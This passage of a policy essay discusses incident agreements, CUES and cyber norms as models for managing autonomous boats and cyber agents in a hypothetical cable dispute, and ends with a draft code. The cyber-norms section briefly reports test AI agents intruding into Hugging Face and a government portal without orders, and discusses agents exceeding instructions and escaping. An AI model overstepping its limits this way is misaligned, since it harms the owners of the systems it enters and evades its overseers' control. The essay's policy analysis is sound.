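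Complaints go through the naval attachés in each capital, and delegations meet every year to discuss them. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes a hard test of this routine. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviet Union might then claim that the United States had breached the agreement and demand a new one. He added that the review was the right place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow but refused the more lavish entertainment.

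Both navies had good reasons to keep to the agreement. Each navy's captains could endanger the other's crews, and neither side had to give up any ships or weapons. Complaints also brought results. The American navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that some forms of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans complained about them, and that the US Navy had changed how its own aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Naval officers ran the talks, which probably helped to keep other disputes out of them. In 1980, for example, the Soviet delegates repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

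Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He had access to the reports but was not a neutral judge, and the end of the Vietnam War had also removed one cause of close encounters. Other NATO members adopted the idea. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements with Greece and Portugal, and one that Turkey signed with Russia as late as 2004.

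The agreement worked less well when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American ships asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The dispute was about who could sail where, and the agreement covered only the high seas. State A and State B have the same problem, since both claim the waters around the cable. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea, but the reviews continued. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a meeting in May 2021, after the pandemic prevented one in 2020.

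### The code for unplanned encounters

In April 2014 the 21 navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, including those of China and the United States, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). An unofficial English and Japanese transcription, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), shows that the code closely resembles the 1972 agreement. Under the code, a prudent commander avoids aiming weapons or fire-control radar at another ship, shining lights on its bridge or staging mock attacks near it. CUES adds radio channels, standard phrases and advice on lasers.

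CUES is not legally binding, which made it easier to accept. China had opposed earlier drafts because they suggested the code had legal standing. But the symposium does not settle disputes about incidents, and the code doesn't set up annual meetings between pairs of rivals. Unlike the Soviet delegation in 1980, a navy that breaks the code therefore doesn't have to explain itself to the other side.

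The code also applies only when ships or aircraft meet "casually or unexpectedly". Under the code, navies should handle planned contact using procedures that their governments have agreed on. Two fleets that patrol the same cable every night do not meet by chance, so State A and State B would need their own procedures even if both had adopted CUES.

### Rules written for a crew

The 1972 agreement excludes most autonomous systems because it defines warships as having a crew under naval discipline and aircraft as manned. CUES explicitly covers unmanned aircraft but doesn't mention unmanned ships. An uncrewed patrol boat might count as a naval auxiliary under CUES, which defines auxiliaries by ownership and use instead of by crew, but a rival could dispute that.

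China and the United States had such a dispute in 2016, when China seized the American underwater drone and called it an "unidentified object", while the United States claimed sovereign immunity for it. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects more arguments of this kind as uncrewed craft multiply, because a device that isn't legally a vessel may have weaker navigation rights.

The general law of the sea has similar gaps. Rule 5 of the IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". The U.S. Naval Institute argues that uncrewed vessels must follow these regulations but that a remote lookout doesn't satisfy the rule, because the maritime community takes the rule to require a person on board. On that reading, State A's boats break the rule whenever they leave harbour.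 Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the duty to help people in danger at sea, which an uncrewed boat may be unable to perform.

Changing the definitions would fix only part of this, because the rules themselves rely on a captain's judgement. Under CUES, commanders should keep a safe distance, taking into account the crew's training and how well they understand the other ship's intentions, but a boat's software needs a specific distance. The Soviet preference for fixed distances therefore suits machines better than the American preference for general rules of conduct, although the Americans won the argument in 1972. Radar and satellite positioning also make distances much easier to measure now than they were then.

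Radio is another weak point. CUES calls for voice messages in English, normally starting on VHF channel 16. The duty officer can answer for a boat while the link to shore works. If the link fails, software could answer instead, but the rival wouldn't know whether anyone was bound by the reply.

Autonomous boats could easily adopt an old signal for disabled ships. Under CUES, a disabled ship shows two black balls by day or two red lights at night, one above the other. A boat with a jammed rudder could switch on the lights by itself. If State B's boat had done so before it hit State A's, the officer would have had a useful clue within seconds.

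### A proposal for autonomous incidents

*AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, CNAS, 2021) proposes several measures for military AI, including an "international autonomous incidents agreement." This would adapt the 1972 agreement to autonomous systems, mainly in the air and at sea, and has three main provisions.

States could agree in writing on how their autonomous systems should behave when they meet. The agreement need not be legally binding, but it should be explicit enough for both sides to know what to expect. Horowitz and Scharre compare it with prize law, the old rules on which ships a captain could stop or seize in wartime. Like an autonomous system, a captain months from home had to act without further instructions, so governments had to settle the rules beforehand. Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that leave whoever breaks them worse off. For example,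 an army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason not to surrender.

Second, states would share information about planned deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. State A might not want to reveal its patrol times, but it could announce that six boats instead of four will be near the cable next week. State B would then have less reason to read the increase as preparation for a seizure.

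Third, the two militaries would consult each other about questions and incidents, possibly over a hotline. If the consultations are regular, they would replicate the most successful feature of the 1972 agreement.

If rivals can't agree on rules, a state could announce its own. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a state declaring that its autonomous ship will fire back if fired on. They suggest the situation could be stable if every state adopted this rule and no machine fired first. But that holds only if the machines never mistake a harmless act for an attack. If two boats follow the same rule with jammers, a single false alarm can keep them jamming each other indefinitely. It would be safer, though less impressive, for a state to declare that its boats will only protect themselves and report the incident.

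Horowitz and Scharre suggest two further measures to accompany the agreement. The first is to use paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a system is. They acknowledge that an owner might lie, and that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define when one machine has several modes. A light that meant "this boat may jam without human approval" would be more useful than one that meant "level 3". The second is for states to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. But staying out may look like giving up a claim, so the areas where this would help most are also the hardest to agree on.

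The main advantage of the proposal is that a rival can see whether a boat obeys it, because the boat's distance, speed and lights are visible even though its program is hidden. This applies to vehicles, but a rival can see very little of what a network defence does until it breaks into a system.

Earlier agreements give mixed evidence about how well this would work. The United States and China signed accords on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet unsafe encounters continued. India and China clashed on their border in 2020 despite several agreements, but CNAS thinks these agreements probably kept the death toll down because both sides generally avoided using firearms. Rules can also collapse when a new technology makes them too harmful to obey. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow prize law, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine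 warfare. A rule that made State A's boats stop and wait while State B cut the cable would probably fail for the same reason.

### Why start with voluntary measures

The most promising first steps are probably confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and make misreading less likely. Notification is one example. Lonergan, who co-wrote *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, argues for them in *War on the Rocks*. These measures don't require either side to give up a capability, which matters because arms control is hard to apply to AI. The same technology has civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect, and states don't want to disclose what they can do. States also don't know how valuable military AI will become, which makes them reluctant to limit it now.

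A state can easily leave a voluntary arrangement. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself. But other states can still learn something when one stops following an arrangement. If State B has announced its exercises for two years and then holds one without notice, State A has an early warning that something has changed.

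These measures also work less well for AI, because software can change quickly and without visible signs. A description of how a boat's software behaves may be wrong after the next update, whereas a notice that ten ships will sail on Tuesday stays useful until then. Observers who can count the tanks at an exercise can't check whether four familiar boats have become more aggressive. Notices about AI should therefore describe changes that will affect the rival, such as a new response to jamming, as well as equipment.

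### Norms for cyberspace

In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on 11 general, voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts. They should not harm other states' computer emergency response teams or use their own to carry out attacks. After an incident, they should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context and how hard it is to tell who was responsible.

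The norms had a poor start. The UN General Assembly called on states to follow them on 23 December 2015. That day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Another round of expert talks failed in 2017. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021, but hackers attacked the Viasat satellite network less than a year later.

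Despite these failures, the norms give victims an agreed standard to cite, and nobody knows how many attacks governments decided against because of them. But any restraint in cyberspace seems to come more from the unspoken limits and incentives that already applied before 2015 than from the norms, which carry no penalties.

Five years of UN talks ended in July 2025 with an agreement to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. It has regular plenary sessions, smaller groups on particular topics and a review every five years. It works by consensus, which lets any large cyber power block a new rule, so it is more likely to help states apply the existing norms than to produce strict limits on autonomous cyber agents. It could still be valuable if it gave states a regular place to discuss incidents, though nearly 200 governments are unlikely to talk as frankly as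 two navies would.

The wording of the norms also leaves a gap for autonomous agents, because two of the most important norms depend on whether a state acted "knowingly" or "intentionally". When OpenAI's test agents entered Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, nobody had ordered the intrusions and no government seems to have known about them. A state whose agent exceeded its instructions could also say that it neither ordered nor knew about the intrusion, and this might be true. The norms would cover such cases better if they also required states to supervise their agents and to report an escape once they discovered it.

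European law has a similar gap, according to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026). The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, including some of the agents that matter most here. The EU's cybersecurity rules mainly require products to be checked before sale, but an agent's behaviour can change afterwards when it receives new tools or reads a malicious instruction. Csernatoni and Pawlak want continuous monitoring, logs of what agents do, shared channels for reporting failures and the power to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes.

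Those measures would help a company notice that its agent had escaped, but they wouldn't bind a rival's military. European governments would probably also resist opening their military systems to such checks. Csernatoni and Pawlak also suggest controlling the services that agents need, such as cloud computing, hosting and payments. This might hinder criminals and some proxies, but a large state can run agents on its own computers.

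### Human control and red lines

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China went further in its statement after the September 2026 summit in Washington, affirming that "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks.

The 2024 statement is clearer because it names one decision, although it doesn't explain how either country would verify the promise. The 2026 wording is broad and gives no specifics, so a state could jam a rival's boat automatically and still maintain that its AI was under human control, because a person had written the rule and could switch it off.

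Red lines on particular uses could be more precise. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang made an American and a Chinese case for limits on AI in national security in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. It helps that experts from both countries are involved, because a limit proposed by only one side tends to look like a trap to the other. But neither government has adopted Sisson and Jiang's ideas.

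Csernatoni and Pawlak want red lines against autonomous cyber operations that target civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals or the command systems for nuclear weapons. These are sensible places to begin, because an attack on any of these targets could do great harm and few governments would openly defend one. Agreement would be harder on the cable, which State A would call civilian infrastructure but State B would call a military target because it suspects that the cable carries sensors for tracking submarines. Most incidents between the boats would also fall far short of any red line.

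### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The longest-running talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in November 2026 ended with a two-year mandate for further work but no treaty on autonomous weapons.

More than 120 states have supported binding rules on autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross have also supported them, and called for a treaty by the end of 2026. Supporters mostly want to ban weapons that people can't adequately control or predict and to regulate the rest. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

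Russia, the United States and India have been among the main opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Some opponents add that it is too early to define them, or that more precise weapons may spare civilians. The three countries also have or are developing the systems a treaty would restrict. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can block what most states want. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could avoid their veto but might not bind the states that have the most of these weapons.

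Even a strong treaty would do little to protect the cable. The talks cover weapons and the laws of war, but State A's boats have no guns and the two governments are at peace. The rules that do apply short of war mostly assume that people make the decisions.

| Instrument | Does it cover systems without a crew? | Does it cover hostile acts below war? |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 agreement | No, by its definitions | Yes, on the high seas |
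| 2014 code (CUES) | Aircraft explicitly, ships only by interpretation | Yes, in unplanned encounters |
| 2015 cyber norms | Yes, but key rules depend on knowledge or intent | Yes |
| 2024 US–China statement | Only for nuclear decisions | No |
| 2026 Chinese summit statement | Yes, in very general terms | Not specifically |
| Geneva talks | Yes, if they are weapons | Barely |

### Four obstacles and how to reduce them

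Governments may mean different things by "human control". One may want a person to approve each act, while another is satisfied if a person wrote the program. Rivals can avoid this disagreement by regulating acts and leaving the concept undefined. A rule such as "No boat jams until 30 seconds after a warning" doesn't mention human control, but it gives a person time to step in, and the other side can measure the delay. The person may not use the 30 seconds well, but the rule at least removes the race to respond within one second.

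A rival also can't rely on inspecting the software, which may change overnight. For boats, watching what they do is a fair substitute. If State B's boats broke a distance rule in 1 encounter in 100, and the fleets met ten times a day, State A would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach within a month. State A would need much longer to learn how the boats behave in rare situations, such as when one has lost its link and a rival is grappling it.

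For those cases, the two states could use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Each state would send its rival a fingerprint of every boat's log once an hour. If two boats collided, each state would hand over its boat's log, and the other could check that nobody had altered it since the fingerprint was sent. Otherwise the logs would stay secret. This makes it harder to invent a steering fault afterwards, though it doesn't prove that the log was accurate when recorded. No navy is known to have tried this with a rival.

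Deniability is a harder problem, because a state may not want others to know what it is responsible for. Baker points out that authorities at sea rely heavily on signals that vessels send voluntarily, and that victims have let suspected culprits go for lack of conclusive evidence. If a state can disown a boat, it can harass its rival with few consequences. In cyberspace, a few people can operate a very large number of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had 1.5 million agent accounts and only about 17,000 human operators, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak.

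The best remedy is to reward states for making their systems identifiable. State A and State B could agree that marked boats are safe from seizure, but that either side may tow an unmarked boat away from the cable. The owner could recover it only by admitting ownership. Deniability also has a drawback, since a state that has disowned its boats before will struggle to persuade anyone that the next collision was an accident. A state whose boats have ten accidents for every planned ramming may gain more from being believed about the accidents than from being able to deny the rammings. None of this will stop a government that is willing to lose a $200,000 boat every week, and there is no obvious equivalent for a cyber agent that hides behind other people's computers.

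Finally, governments worry that what they do for convenience will become a legal obligation. Customary international law develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If State A keeps 200 metres from State B's boats and announces its exercises, it may fear that a court will one day treat this as acceptance of State B's claim to the waters. Harmful practices can also gain acceptance. If both sides seize each other's boats for ten years without protest, seizure will start to look permissible.

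The agreement can remove most of the legal risk by stating that nothing the parties do under it affects their claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains such a clause, and rival claimants have worked in Antarctica under it ever since. If the code is voluntary, it is also harder to argue that states followed it because they considered it law. The practical risk remains, because State B's officers will come to expect the 200 metres and may treat any change as hostile. An expiry date would help, because both sides would regularly have to confirm or revise the arrangement.

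### A draft code for the cable

State A and State B could start with the following rules, which combine parts of the naval agreements with measures for machines:

1. Nothing that either state does under this code strengthens or weakens its claim to the waters.
2. The code covers every government boat without a crew within five kilometres of the cable, whether a person steers it or not, and the programs that defend the two fleets' networks.
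3. Each boat broadcasts its identity and shows an agreed light. Either state may tow away a boat that does neither, and must return it if the other state claims it.
4. Boats stay at least 200 metres apart. If two come closer, both slow down and turn away.
5. No boat jams, blocks or grapples a marked boat without an officer's order. It first sends a coded warning and waits 30 seconds.
6. A boat that can't steer shows two red lights, and other boats stay 500 metres away from it.
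7. If a boat detects interference, its owner may ask the other state to switch off its jammers and test transmitters near the cable for two minutes, up to twice a day.
8. A state that seizes a marked boat returns it within seven days without opening its computers.
9. Neither network defence acts on computers outside its own network. Neither state enters the systems of cable-repair ships or emergency response teams.
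10. Each state gives three days' notice of exercises and of software updates that change how its boats respond to the other side.
11. Each state sends hourly fingerprints of its boats' logs, and hands over the relevant logs within three days of a collision or seizure.
12. Officers from both navies meet every three months, and neither state may postpone a meeting because of an incident. The code lapses after a year unless both states renew it.

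Several of these rules have precedents. The covered area in rule 2 resembles the "special caution areas" in the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1989. That agreement also dealt with interference with command networks. CUES already advises ships that suffer interference to find the source and ask it to stop. Rule 7 turns that request into a test of whether State B is the source. If the interference continues after State B has switched off its transmitters, a storm or a third party becomes a more likely cause. State B could keep one jammer running to mislead State A, but a second boat's receiver might trace the signal.

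The waiting time and the distance limit need to be checked against each other. A boat at 20 knots covers about 310 metres in the 30 seconds between warning and jamming. If State A wants to be able to jam the boat before it comes within 200 metres, it has to give the warning while the boat is still more than 510 metres away. State A's planners may decide that this is too early, because many boats at that distance will turn away by themselves. They could shorten the wait to 15 seconds or accept that some boats will get closer.

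A state could abuse rule 6 by having a boat pretend to be disabled and drift over the cable with its lights on. The code should therefore let either side tow a disabled boat clear after an hour, at low speed and after telling the owner. Rule 9 is the weakest, because State A can't confirm that State B's network defence is staying inside State B's own networks. It can only detect violations. Compliance with that rule depends mostly on each state's fear of discovery, so State A shouldn't relax its own defences because of it.

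The navies should rehearse the code before they rely on it. American and Chinese ships practised CUES together in December 2014, eight months after its adoption. State A and State B could do the same with two boats each, well away from the cable, in an exercise that includes a lost link and a false report of jamming. If they can't agree on all twelve rules, a workable first version would have three: the identity signals, the 200-metre distance and the quarterly meeting. Each side can check from its own boats whether the other is following the first two, and it can use the meeting to raise anything the other nine rules would have covered.
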